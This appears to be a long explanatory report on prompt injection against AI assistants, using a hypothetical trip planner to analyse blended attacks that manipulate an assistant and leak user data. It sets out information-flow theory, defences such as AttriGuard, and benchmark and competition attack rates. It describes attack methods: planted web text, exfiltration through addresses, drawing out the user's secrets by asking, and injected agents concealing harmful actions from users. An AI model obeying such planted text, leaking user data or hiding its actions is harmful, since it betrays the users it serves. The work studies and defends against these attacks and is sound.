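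The injections now on the web perform badly. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials on 13 models summarising web pages. The models followed the planted instructions in at most 8% of trials when they received plain text, and in 0.2% to 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure. At those lower rates, an attacker needs about 90 to 500 visits from AI systems for each takeover, and the model must then find something valuable and send it out. Researchers achieve far higher rates with carefully prepared attacks, but preparing them takes skill that a criminal could also use for phishing. The tools cost $150 a month, which is probably less of an obstacle than the poor return.

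Both explanations could be true, and the lack of cases still puts some limit on how common the attacks are. If each theft independently had a one in 1,000 chance of being discovered, traced to the assistant and made public, there would be a 37% chance of no public case after 1,000 thefts (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), but less than a 1% chance after 5,000. Nobody knows the real chance, and it could be much lower for an attacker who takes only a name and an employer. But a large campaign gives investigators many chances to find one victim, while a government that targets a dozen journalists, as Greshake and colleagues imagined, could easily go unnoticed.

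## Why do separate defences against manipulation and against leaks miss the combination?

Vendors have often fixed the manipulation and the leak separately. OpenAI's fix for SpAIware, for example, stopped the leak but still let web pages write to ChatGPT's memory. In *Trust No AI*, Rehberger (2024) sorts attacks by whether they damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, and gives each group its own remedies. To protect confidentiality, he recommends measures such as not loading images from untrusted domains and showing users what data a tool is about to send. On integrity, he reports that vendors mostly rely on a notice that AI makes mistakes, and advises developers not to trust the output. He classes SpAIware as a confidentiality attack, although it began with a web page corrupting the assistant's memory. None of his scenarios involves the assistant asking its user questions.

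Computer scientists worked out rules for secrecy and for trust in the 1970s, and in 2001 they developed a way to reason about the two together. This theory shows fairly precisely what a defence misses when it covers only one of them.

### Labels for secrecy and trust

The theory labels each piece of data as secret or public, and as trusted or untrusted. Data is untrusted if an attacker could have written or altered it. The trip planner handles data with all four combinations of labels.

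| | Trusted | Untrusted |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | The user's own note of their home address | A stranger's email in the user's inbox |
| Public | A timetable from an airline the deployer has approved | The Lisbon neighbourhood guide |

When a program combines data, the result takes the stricter label for both secrecy and trust. A summary of the address and the guide is secret because it contains the address, and untrusted because it contains the guide.

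The secrecy rule comes from a model that Bell and LaPadula began to develop in *Secure Computer Systems* (1973). As *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) states it, a program may read only data at or below its own level of secrecy, and may write only to places at or above that level. A program working at the secret level can therefore read a public web page but can't post to one. The limit on writing applies to programs but not to people. A person with access to secrets is trusted to leave them out of a public document, whereas a program may contain a malicious function that someone has hidden in it.

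Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (MITRE, 1977) reversed the directions to get a rule for trust. Under the strict version, a program may read only data at least as trustworthy as itself and alter only data no more trustworthy than itself. A payroll program that follows this rule can't take its figures from a file that anyone can edit.

*SPA* (2026), a design for securing language-model agents, uses the same two rules. Sensitive data should not reach unauthorised destinations, and untrustworthy data should not influence actions that need trustworthy inputs.

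If the trip planner had to obey both rules, it would be nearly useless. The strict trust rule would forbid it to read the Lisbon guide at all. Biba also described a more lenient version, called the low-water mark, in which a program may read anything but loses trust as it does so:

new trust level = min(current trust level, trust level of the data it reads)

After opening the guide, the planner would count as untrusted and could no longer make a booking. Biba admitted that this version has "rather disagreeable behavior" in practice, since a program can disable itself by reading untrusted data and must restart to recover. If the planner had also searched the user's mailbox, the secrecy rule would stop it from sending anything to outsiders. It could still write the user a private note, marked as unreliable.

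Biba's most permissive policy lets a program read anything and keep its trust level, but makes the program responsible for checking what it reads. An assistant protected only by its model's training works much like this. Biba expected someone to verify that the program checked its input properly, and nobody knows how to verify this for a language model.

### The exceptions a trip planner needs

To book a flight, an assistant must give the airline the traveller's name, so secret data has to reach an outsider. It also relies on prices and times from web pages to choose the flight, so untrusted data has to influence a payment. An assistant that did neither would be of little use for arranging travel.

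Useful systems needed exceptions long before language models existed. Sandhu describes a design for commercial data processing that let the people controlling the system break the rule and move data to a less secret level. Computer scientists call this deliberate release declassification. The corresponding exception for trust is endorsement, treating untrusted data as trusted, usually after some check or decision.

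Suppose the trip planner's deployer allows one exception of each kind. The planner may send a user's name and travel dates to any hotel where it asks about a room, and it may take the names of hotels from web pages. Someone responsible for preventing leaks would allow the first, because hotels need to know who is coming, and someone responsible for preventing manipulation would allow the second, because a bad recommendation would, at worst, send the user to a disappointing hotel. But together the two exceptions allow the owner of the Lisbon guide to list a hotel that doesn't exist and receive the name and travel dates of everyone whose planner asks about a room there.

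Limiting the amount released doesn't solve the problem either, because the limit doesn't control who chooses what to release. Suppose the planner may reveal any four digits of a payment card to a merchant in each transaction. If the merchant can choose which four, it has all 16 after four transactions.

Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, call this laundering. The attacker gets confidential data out through a release that the system already permits, without breaking the secrecy rule. They conclude that once a system allows any declassification, keeping its secrets depends on its integrity. This is the formal reason the two halves of a blended attack can't be handled separately.

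### Robust declassification

*Robust Declassification* (Zdancewic and Myers, 2001) introduced a condition for systems that have to release some secrets. An attacker must not be able to affect what such a system releases or whether it releases anything. *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* (Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic) later extended the condition to a programming language.

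Myers and colleagues illustrate this with a program that publishes a secret value if a certain switch is on. An attacker who can flip the switch controls whether the program publishes the secret. Even without access to the switch, an attacker who can copy a different secret into the place the program publishes from controls what it publishes. The program is robust only if the attacker can do neither. In the trip planner, the switch corresponds to the decision to send a message, and the published value corresponds to the message's contents. Text planted in the Lisbon guide can change both.

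The condition also has a compact mathematical form. Let O(p, s) stand for everything the guide's owner can observe when the guide contains the text p and the user's secret is s. The planner is robust if, for any two texts p and q and any two secrets s and s′:

if O(p, s) = O(p, s′), then O(q, s) = O(q, s′)

In words, if the owner can't tell two users apart with one version of the page, the owner can't do it with any other version either. The table shows what the owner would see in a successful attack on two users who differ only in their employer.

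| Version of the guide | User works for Tesco | User works for Boots |
|---|---|---|
| Without planted text | One visit to the page | One visit to the page |
| With planted text | One visit, then a request containing "Tesco" | One visit, then a request containing "Boots" |

The top row is the same for both users, and the bottom row isn't, so the planner fails. (A language model's replies also vary by chance, so a real test would compare how often each outcome occurs, over many runs.)

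With robustness, a designer has to check only that the planner releases the right things when nobody is attacking it, because an attack can't make it release anything more. Otherwise, the designer would have to consider every text that anyone might put on a web page.

Showing the failure in the table takes four runs, and Cecchetti and colleagues classify robust declassification as a property of this kind. A monitor on a real conversation observes only one run, in which the planner asks who the user works for and later opens a web address. Telling an attack from good service depends on whether the planner would have asked the same question if the guide had been honest, which the monitor can't observe.

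Programming languages can enforce the condition without running everything four times, by allowing declassification only at points in the program that an attacker can't influence. This rule is stricter than necessary, but a computer can check it in advance. Such a point is hard to find inside a language model that has just read a dozen web pages, so the decision to release has to be made elsewhere. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) tracks labels in the software underneath the model, where planted text can't alter them. *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication* (2026) draws on robust declassification to distinguish between influencing a release and having the authority to make one.

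### When some influence is legitimate

Taken literally, robust declassification would forbid ordinary travel planning. Suppose the guide's owner also runs a real guesthouse, the guide recommends it, and the user books a room there and gets exactly what they wanted. The owner would not have the user's name without the recommendation, so untrusted text has affected the release of the user's private information.

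Myers and colleagues accept that the condition is too strict for many systems and offer a weaker one, qualified robustness, which allows untrusted data limited influence through endorsement. In the trip planner, the user could endorse the guesthouse by choosing it from a list. The guide would then have influenced which business receives the booking details, but the booking form would still determine what those details are, so they would not include an employer's name unless the user added it.

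Endorsement can go wrong as well. In an example from Cecchetti and colleagues, Alice and Bob are the two bidders in a sealed-bid auction. Bob can't read Alice's bid, but he submits a bid defined as hers plus one. The auctioneer accepts it as an ordinary bid, and Bob wins by the smallest possible margin. The auctioneer's mistake was to endorse a bid that depended on a secret Bob couldn't see. Cecchetti and colleagues therefore add a condition called transparent endorsement, which forbids endorsing information that its supposed provider could not have seen.

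This applies directly to the approval dialogs some assistants use. Suppose the planner asks the user to approve a link from the Lisbon guide, and the address contains a string that encodes the user's employer. The guide's owner doesn't know the employer and so can't have written that address. The model wrote it after reading the user's mail. Approving it as "a link from the guide" repeats the auctioneer's mistake, and the user can't tell from looking at the address that the model wrote it.

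OpenAI let ChatGPT open addresses only as it had received them. That rule removed this error, since an unaltered address contains nothing the page's owner didn't know. But which address the model opened could still depend on the user's secrets, and ZombieAgent used that choice to spell them out.

### The lethal trifecta

Most people who connect an assistant to their email will never read a formal definition. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) offers a simpler rule, which is to avoid combining private data, untrusted content and external communication. In terms of labels, these are respectively a secret input, an input the attacker controls, and an output the attacker can observe.

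Removing any one of them satisfies the formula above automatically:

- Without private data, the users have no secrets that could make the attacker's view differ.
- Without untrusted content, the attacker has no text to change, so p and q are the same.
- Without external communication, the attacker sees the same thing whatever happens, namely nothing.

So an attack on robust declassification needs all three. In theory, a system could have all three and still be robust if its release decisions never depended on the untrusted part. Willison treats the combination as dangerous in itself because a language model can't reliably tell whose instructions it is following. That seems right for an assistant without protection outside the model.

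The three conditions are easy to meet by accident. Email alone provides private data, a way for strangers to send text and often a way to send replies. Willison also describes a flaw in GitHub's official tool server, which met all three conditions by itself. It could read problem reports that anyone could file on a public project, read the user's private code, and publish changes where the attacker would see them. He points out that vendors have usually fixed such flaws in their own products by blocking the route through which data could leave, but they can't do this for users who combine tools from different sources.

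Blended attacks can get private data by asking the user for it, which people applying the rule are likely to overlook. If an assistant can browse the web but has no access to mail, files or memory, they might count only two of the three conditions and consider it safe. Greshake and colleagues directed Bing Chat to find out its user's name, which didn't require access to a mailbox. An assistant that holds a conversation should therefore count as having access to private data from the start.

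Persistent memory causes a similar miscount, because the conditions don't have to be present at the same time. The assistant might read a web page in one conversation, and the user might discuss an illness in another weeks later. Each conversation may look safe if examined separately.

### Defences that examine one part

A defence against only one half of the attack can still stop all of it. If nothing can leave the assistant, an attacker gets nothing, however badly the assistant behaves. The trip planner can't work under that restriction, so its defences have to allow some questions, searches and messages and block others. A careful blended attack passes the tests used by all four common ways of doing this.

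Software that checks for off-task behaviour compares what the assistant does with what the user asked for, and stops it if the two don't match. This should catch a planner that suddenly transfers money, and the version of VortexPIA in which a model solved a geometry problem and then asked for a medical history. But the trip planner's questions about an employer or a pick-up address would pass, because they suit the task and the check doesn't test who wanted them asked. People judge questions in much the same way, which is why so many participants in the trial by Zhan and colleagues answered.

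A stricter check could allow only questions that the task requires. For a hotel booking, it would allow questions about the user's name and dates but not their employer. This would stop more attacks, but it would also block many of the helpful questions that make an assistant better than a form, including the question about an employer that gets the user a company discount.

**Access control** limits which data a program may open and which tools it may use. The trip planner is authorised to read the user's mail and to write to hotels, so access control does not flag a search for a delivery receipt followed by an email to a stranger.

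Sandhu illustrates the weakness with an example. Tom has a private file and allows Dick to read it, but not Harry. Dick is honest, but he uses a text editor that Harry wrote. While Dick works, the editor secretly copies Tom's file and gives Harry permission to read the copy. Every step was authorised, because the editor ran with Dick's permissions and the rules placed no limit on copying. Sandhu's remedy is mandatory labels that stay with the copied data and that no user or program can remove. A hijacked assistant resembles Harry's editor, except that nobody had to tamper with the software in advance. The assistant worked as intended until it read a malicious web page.

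Myers and colleagues describe the same limit more abstractly. Access control can stop an attacker from releasing a secret directly, while robustness also stops the attacker from influencing a release that someone else is allowed to make.

A personal-data filter checks outgoing text for things like names, addresses and card numbers. The model can get round it by rewriting the data, as in ShadowLeak, or by spelling it out through a fixed list of web addresses, as in ZombieAgent. Sandhu calls such indirect routes covert channels and notes that the classical security models don't cover them. He adds that they are hard to detect and take substantial resources to close.

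A filter that looks only at the text has trouble even with an address in plain text. The hotel's booking form and the attacker's server receive the same street and postcode, so the filter has to block both or neither.

Inference is a problem for labels as well as for filters. Under the classical rule, anything derived from two public facts is also labelled public. A preference for avoiding Stansted and the dates of a school holiday may each seem too trivial to protect, but together they suggest where a family lives. Labels can prevent this only if the system marks everything the user says as secret.

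*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* uses a separate call to a language model to recognise secrets by their meaning. The model receives only the protected records and the proposed output, and blocks the output unless the two are unrelated. This check doesn't depend on the format of an address or card number, so it should be harder to evade by rewording. But it can compare the output only with records already labelled as protected, so an answer the user has just typed would need a label as soon as it arrived.

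The user voluntarily told the assistant where they work, and the terms of service probably mention that conversations may be processed. On a simple view of privacy as control over one's secrets, the user consented to sharing this information.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why that view is wrong. She argues that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. A patient tells a doctor about an illness, and the doctor may tell a specialist, but not the patient's employer. The patient's willingness to tell the doctor doesn't make it acceptable to tell the employer. Nissenbaum describes a flow by five things: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the kind of information, and the terms on which it passes, such as in confidence or for a particular purpose.

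| | What the user agreed to | What the attack does |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it is about | The user | The user |
| Sender | The user | The assistant |
| Recipient | The assistant, and a hotel if it needs to know | The owner of the Lisbon guide |
| Kind of information | Employer | Employer |
| Terms | To look for a company rate | None that the user knows of |

A filter for personal data checks the kind of information, which is the same in both flows. The sender, the recipient and the terms differ, so consent to the first flow doesn't extend to the second. The user couldn't have consented to the second flow, because they didn't know about it.

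Meaningful consent would have to cover a particular transfer. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes software in which each approval is valid once, for one recipient and one exact set of data. This is much closer to what Nissenbaum's theory requires, although the paper does not claim that the design controls what the recipient does with the data after delivery. The user must also judge whether the recipient is the business it appears to be.

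### Combining the defences

Using all four defences together helps less when the same attacks get past each of them. Suppose each defence misses 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, only one attack in 10,000 gets past all four (0.1⁴ = 0.0001). But if the same well-phrased question passes the off-task check, comes from an authorised assistant, draws out a fact by inference and persuades the user to answer willingly, the defences fail together and can still miss as many as one attack in ten. The real figure for any product lies somewhere between these extremes. Adding defences helps most against crude attacks, which are likely to trigger at least one of them.

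NIST's advice covers the attack unevenly. For indirect injection, NIST (2025) recommends training models to respect an order of trust, detecting injections, and filtering or marking untrusted input. These all aim to prevent the takeover. Since none gives full protection, NIST adds that designers may assume injection will succeed and limit the damage, for example by giving several models different permissions. Although NIST defines the blended attack on the previous page, the list has nothing specific on what a hijacked assistant might ask its user.

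### Dishonest deployers

Robust declassification protects against an attacker when the designer has specified what that attacker can read and alter. A designer who expects the attacker to be the owner of a web page labels the page untrusted and the system prompt trusted. If the attacker is instead a dishonest deployer, those labels are wrong because the deployer wrote the system prompt.

Biba counted a system as having integrity if it behaves as its creator intended, and deliberately left open whether that behaviour was good. By this definition, a trip planner built to spy on its users has perfect integrity. It could also pass the test for robustness against outsiders. If it sends the name of every user's employer to an advertiser, whatever the web pages contain, then no web page influences the release. Myers and colleagues say that robustness does not fully settle whether a release is secure.

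Contextual integrity does cover this case. People share their travel plans with a travel service so it can arrange their trip, and a deployer who keeps the information to sell or exploit breaks the terms on which they shared it. But software can't easily check whether a deployer follows a norm like that, especially when the deployer controls the software.

### Is it only the confused deputy again?

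One could argue that these attacks don't need a new name, because a hijacked assistant is just another confused deputy. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the standard example of such a program.

It took place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that turns a programmer's code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record statistics on its use. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The directory also held the company's billing records, and one user gave the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, it overwrote the records with debugging output.

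Hardy argued that the attack worked because the compiler had some authority from the company and some from the user, and no way to indicate which it was using. Adding checks for forbidden file names would not have helped much, because there were other sensitive files and some users had legitimate reasons to write in that directory. His solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. If the user had needed to supply a capability for the output file, the attack would have failed, because the user had none for the billing records.

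The objection applies to much of the blended attack. When the trip planner searches the mailbox for a delivery receipt because a web page told it to, it uses the user's authority for a stranger's purpose, much as Hardy's compiler used the company's. His remedy also applies to the last stage. If the planner could send messages only to recipients for which the user had given it a capability, the guide's owner would receive nothing, however the planner had obtained the information.

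The objection is weaker for elicitation. Every confused deputy needs some authority to misuse. The compiler could damage only existing files that it had permission to change, and an administrator could in principle have listed them. When an assistant asks who the user works for, it opens no file and uses no permission except the ability to talk to its user, which it can't do without. The user's answer may never have been in any system, in which case no capability can protect it and no list of what the assistant can access will include it.

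Fraudsters have long tricked people into revealing information, and a fake log-in page can collect a password without access to any file. But those victims are dealing with an impostor, so the usual advice is to check whom they are dealing with. That check doesn't protect the user of a hijacked trip planner, who will find the assistant they chose, on its genuine website, asking about their trip.

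## How well do current models and detectors resist?

Someone using a hijacked trip planner is unlikely to notice, so their privacy depends largely on whether the model obeys the planted text. Developers try to prevent this by training the model to resist and by checking what it reads and does. The best models of 2026 withstand most known attacks, but the published rates vary widely depending on who chose the attacks and how many tries the attacker had.

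### Training the model and filtering its input

One kind of training teaches the model to rank instructions by source. The developer shows it many conflicts between sources and rewards it for putting the system prompt above the user, and both above anything a tool returns. A sentence in the Lisbon guide then has the lowest rank, however official it sounds. This training doesn't help if the software later moves the sentence to a trusted position, as it does with saved memories. OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks on this ranking and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Indirect attacks therefore succeeded nearly 300 times as often, though neither score means much unless we know how strong the attacks were.

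Developers can also mark for the model where untrusted text begins and ends. Microsoft calls its version spotlighting and combines it with hardened system prompts and input classifiers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Marking alone may do very little. In tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash in *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time on average with spotlighting and 16.9% without it.

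In adversarial training, the developer attacks its own model and trains it on the attacks that worked. People can't write enough good attacks to sustain this, so OpenAI built a model to write them. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes this automated attacker, which learned through self-play and looks for weaknesses before a model's wider release. OpenAI says its latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so those tests can no longer show whether a new model is better.

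A classifier is a separate program that reads each tool result before the agent does and flags or removes anything that looks like an injection. Strict classifiers also block a lot of harmless text. With one called PIGuard, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded less than 1% of the time, but the agent completed only 35% of its ordinary tasks, down from 58%. PromptArmor, which uses a general-purpose language model to delete injected instructions, stopped slightly more attacks and hardly affected ordinary tasks.

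All these defences depend on recognising a bad instruction by its wording or position. An attacker can phrase a request as company policy or a routine step in the task, so that nothing in it looks like an injection.

### AttriGuard: checking why the agent acts

AttriGuard, published in March 2026, examines the agent's actions instead of the text. Each time the agent proposes a tool call, AttriGuard tests whether the user's request or the outside text caused it. Like robust declassification, the test compares two versions of the outside text, but AttriGuard creates the second version itself.

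Suppose the trip planner has read the Lisbon guide and now proposes an email to the guide's owner, with the user's employer in it. AttriGuard holds the email back and runs the same model again on the same conversation, including everything the agent has done so far, but with the outside text rewritten. A language model does the rewriting in up to three steps:

- It turns anything that resembles code or a tool call into ordinary prose.
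- It turns instructions to the reader into reports, so that "you should send" becomes "the text states that" someone should send.
- At the strictest setting, it also weakens any reasons the text gives for doing something.

This should preserve the facts in the guide, but its commands lose most of their influence. If the user asked the planner to write to a hotel, the second run will probably propose the same email, but if the guide caused the email, it should disappear. In that case, AttriGuard blocks the email and gives the agent an empty result with a warning to return to the user's task.

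He and colleagues define the quantity they would ideally measure as the control effect of the outside text on a proposed call c:

control effect(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

Here p(c) is the probability that the model makes the call after reading the original text, and p₀(c) is the probability after it reads a version rewritten to inform the model but not direct it. If the rewriting cuts the chance that the model sends an email from 80% to 2%, the control effect is log(40), or about 3.7. A call that is equally likely either way has a control effect of zero. Commercial models usually don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard checks only whether an equivalent call appears in the second run. That call must use the same tool, and if the details differ, another language model judges whether the original call still fits what the user asked for.

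The agent keeps working from the original text, because rewriting can drop a price or date the agent needs. When the researchers gave an agent only the rewritten text, it completed 62% of its ordinary tasks instead of 71%.

AttriGuard was tested on AgentDojo, using 882 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The fixed attacks used four standard templates. The adaptive attacks, run on a sample of 61 cases, used an automated attacker that had information about how the defence worked and received feedback on which calls it blocked. It was allowed 200 attempts at each case.

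| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 16.9% | Not tested |
| PIGuard | 34.8% | 0.9% | 52.5% |
| PromptArmor | 54.4% | 0.5% | 29.5% |
| MELON, another detector | 54.4% | 0.3% | 82.0% |
| AttriGuard | 67.4% | 0% | 6.6% |

MELON did best of the three older detectors against fixed attacks and worst against adaptive ones. AttriGuard's 6.6% is four cases out of 61, and giving the attacker 500 attempts didn't increase that figure. However, AttriGuard's developers, He and colleagues, ran the attack themselves, and an outsider might look harder for a way through. The models they used are also well behind those of late 2026.

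AttriGuard roughly tripled the time per task, from 11 to 32 seconds with Gemini and from 14 to 41 with Llama 3.3 70B. It also doubled the text that Llama had to process. The Llama agent completed about 20% fewer of AgentDojo's travel tasks because every legitimate tool call had to pass AttriGuard's comparison, and some of those tasks take 18 calls. The AttriGuard paper suggests asking the user about a suspicious call instead of blocking it, but that would bring back the problem of users approving things they can't judge.

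Every attack that got past AttriGuard aimed to make the agent visit a certain website. The attacker could present the site as a source of further information, and an agent looking for information might well visit it without being told to. Opening further websites is most of a trip planner's job and also one of the ways data gets out, so 6.6% understates how much this exception matters for the planner. A web address containing the name of the user's employer would be harder to present as a helpful extra step.

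The larger gap is elicitation, because AttriGuard checks tool calls but not questions to the user. If the guide makes the planner ask who the user works for, the question reaches the user unchecked. AttriGuard can still block the later email that contains the answer.

### A competition with hidden attacks

Attacks written by people often work better than standard templates. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. The agents used tools such as email, wrote code, or controlled a computer through its screen.

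Participants had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, keep it from revealing the attack in its final reply. In one scenario, the user asked about urgent emails, and the planted text made the agent mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A program usually checked the action, and a language model judged whether the reply revealed the attack.

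Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of attempts) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Agents using tools were the most vulnerable (4.8%), followed by those controlling a screen (3.1%) and those writing code (2.5%). Most of the models ran without the extended reasoning that users can often switch on.

These rates would have been about two to four times as high if the attacks had not also been required to stay hidden. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the check on its reply, giving the reported 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, only about 24% of the harmful actions also passed that check.

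An attack can be designed to leave no trace. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) found that this depends on whether the agent goes back to the user's task after following the injection. If it does, the final answer looks normal, as when the trip planner returns to comparing hotels.

The competition's rates overstate real risk in one way and understate it in another. Participants could read the whole conversation and knew which tool call they had to produce. The owner of the Lisbon guide would have neither advantage, so Dziemian and colleagues call the results an upper bound for attacks completed in a single turn. But the averages also include beginners' failed experiments, which a skilled attacker would discard before publishing anything.

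When the researchers tried the 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 on other models, the attacks worked 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. The guide's owner doesn't know which assistant will read the page, so they would do best to prepare the attack against the strongest model available.

Gray Swan relaunched its contest for AI agents in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

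### Rates for the models of 2026

Gray Swan and its partners also made a benchmark from newer competition attacks, with 28 scenarios involving coding, tools and screen control. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) gives results for 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked on several models. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once.

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
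|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 5.9% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 43.9% |

Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, but tested competitors' models through their public services, which may have had some. Anthropic doesn't say in its description of the benchmark whether the attacks had to stay hidden. It has an interest in the ranking, though outsiders supplied the attacks. The attacks existed before the test, so the 2.0% doesn't measure what someone could achieve by targeting Opus 5 specifically.

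Later figures come from Gray Swan's own tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, with Anthropic's models close behind. The figure for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A developer who builds a trip planner on a freely downloadable model may start with a compromise rate closer to 94% than to 2%. The tracker's ranking differs from Anthropic's, and its figures may not be comparable with those in the table. Gray Swan keeps the test items in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private so that model developers can't train on them, even by accident.

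Safeguards outside the model can matter more than the model. The technology news site VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's May 2026 system card, reports that attacks on a browser agent using Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Anthropic runs probes that inspect tool results for injected instructions and, in some products, a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. A company that builds its own assistant on the same model doesn't necessarily get either safeguard.

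Browser-based prompt injections succeeded in none of 129 scenarios against Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That is the best result so far, and the trip planner mostly browses the web. But even if the scenarios were a random sample of all those an attacker might try, a model vulnerable in 2.3% of all such scenarios would still have a 5% chance of a perfect score (0.977¹²⁹).

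Few results measure data theft alone. Anthropic's 28 scenarios include stealing private data, destroying data, compromising systems and making payments, and the published rates combine them. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor (not the filter of the same name), also includes data theft among its attackers' goals. The company says no other known benchmark has recorded a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon, although Gray Swan's tracker now reports a rate of 2.5% for it. The clearest figures for data theft alone come from narrower experiments, such as Alizadeh and colleagues' test with a fictitious bank.

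### From one attempt to many

An assistant that reads outside material all day gives attackers many chances. If each exposure to an attack has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A single attack attempt against Opus 5 succeeds 0.2% of the time. At that rate, the chance that at least one attack succeeds in 100 independent exposures is about 18%. An exposure means reading a page or email that contains an attack, and nearly all pages contain none.

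Real exposures aren't independent, as results for repeated attempts show. The last column of the table applies the formula to the success rate for one attempt.

| Model and test | One attempt | Reported for repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
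| Claude Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, same benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, screen control without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 from an earlier VentureBeat article. The formula for independent attempts is nearly right for ten attempts but greatly overestimates the attacker's success for 100 or more. By that formula, an attacker would have needed eight attempts to reach a 78.6% success rate against Opus 4.6.

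The likely reason is that some situations are much easier to exploit than others. Attacks succeed within a few attempts in the easy situations and keep failing in the rest. In an extreme case, an average success rate of 1% could mean that the attack always works in one situation out of 100 and never works in the other 99. Someone who tries 100 times in a randomly chosen situation then has a 1% chance of success, rather than the 63% they would have if every attempt had an independent 1% chance.

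The expected number of successes is the same in both cases, but the successes come together instead of being spread out. Millions of people use the same model, so an attack that works on one person's assistant will probably work on many others, and the attacker will keep using it until somebody notices. Attackers also learn from failure. Single attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time in the open competition and 4.7% of the time when they came from a selection of very strong attacks, so the quality of the attacks matters as much as their number.

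A blended attack also has to get through its later stages. The numbers in this table are invented to show how the stages combine.

| Invented case | Takeover | Disclosure | Exit | Complete theft | At least one theft in 100 independent exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 60% | 30% | 0.36% | 30% |
| Model ten times harder to hijack | 0.2% | 60% | 30% | 0.036% | 3.5% |
| Exit ten times harder | 2% | 60% | 3% | 0.036% | 3.5% |

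Making any one stage of the attack ten times less likely to succeed reduces the overall risk by the same amount, so a developer can choose whichever stage is cheapest to improve. Many tests count an attack as successful only if it ends in a harmful action, such as an email sent to the attacker. Their published rates already include the later stages, so multiplying them by the chance that data leaves the system would count that chance twice.

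### When attackers adapt

The attack success rate published for a defence usually describes attacks that predate it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) studied attackers who know the defence and adapt to it. Dziemian and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that adaptive attacks easily get past defences with reported attack success rates of 0%.

He and colleagues took their adaptive test from the same framework. One model keeps a varied collection of attacks and another makes new versions of the most promising ones. A scoring program tries each on the target and feeds the result back. The approach needs many attempts and some sign of which came closest, but it doesn't require understanding why a defence fails. An attacker who owns a single web page doesn't see how a visiting assistant reacts, but can open an account with the same assistant and practise there.

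Human attackers can do the same with a finished product. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an auto mode that replaces requests for the user's permission with an automatic safety check. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful attacks. Rehberger then made a targeted attack that worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample. It gave the model no harmful instruction, so a check that looks for such instructions would not detect it. Both results can be correct, because the firm measured resistance to its 72 scenarios and Rehberger looked for an attack outside that set. His attack ran code but did not test data theft.

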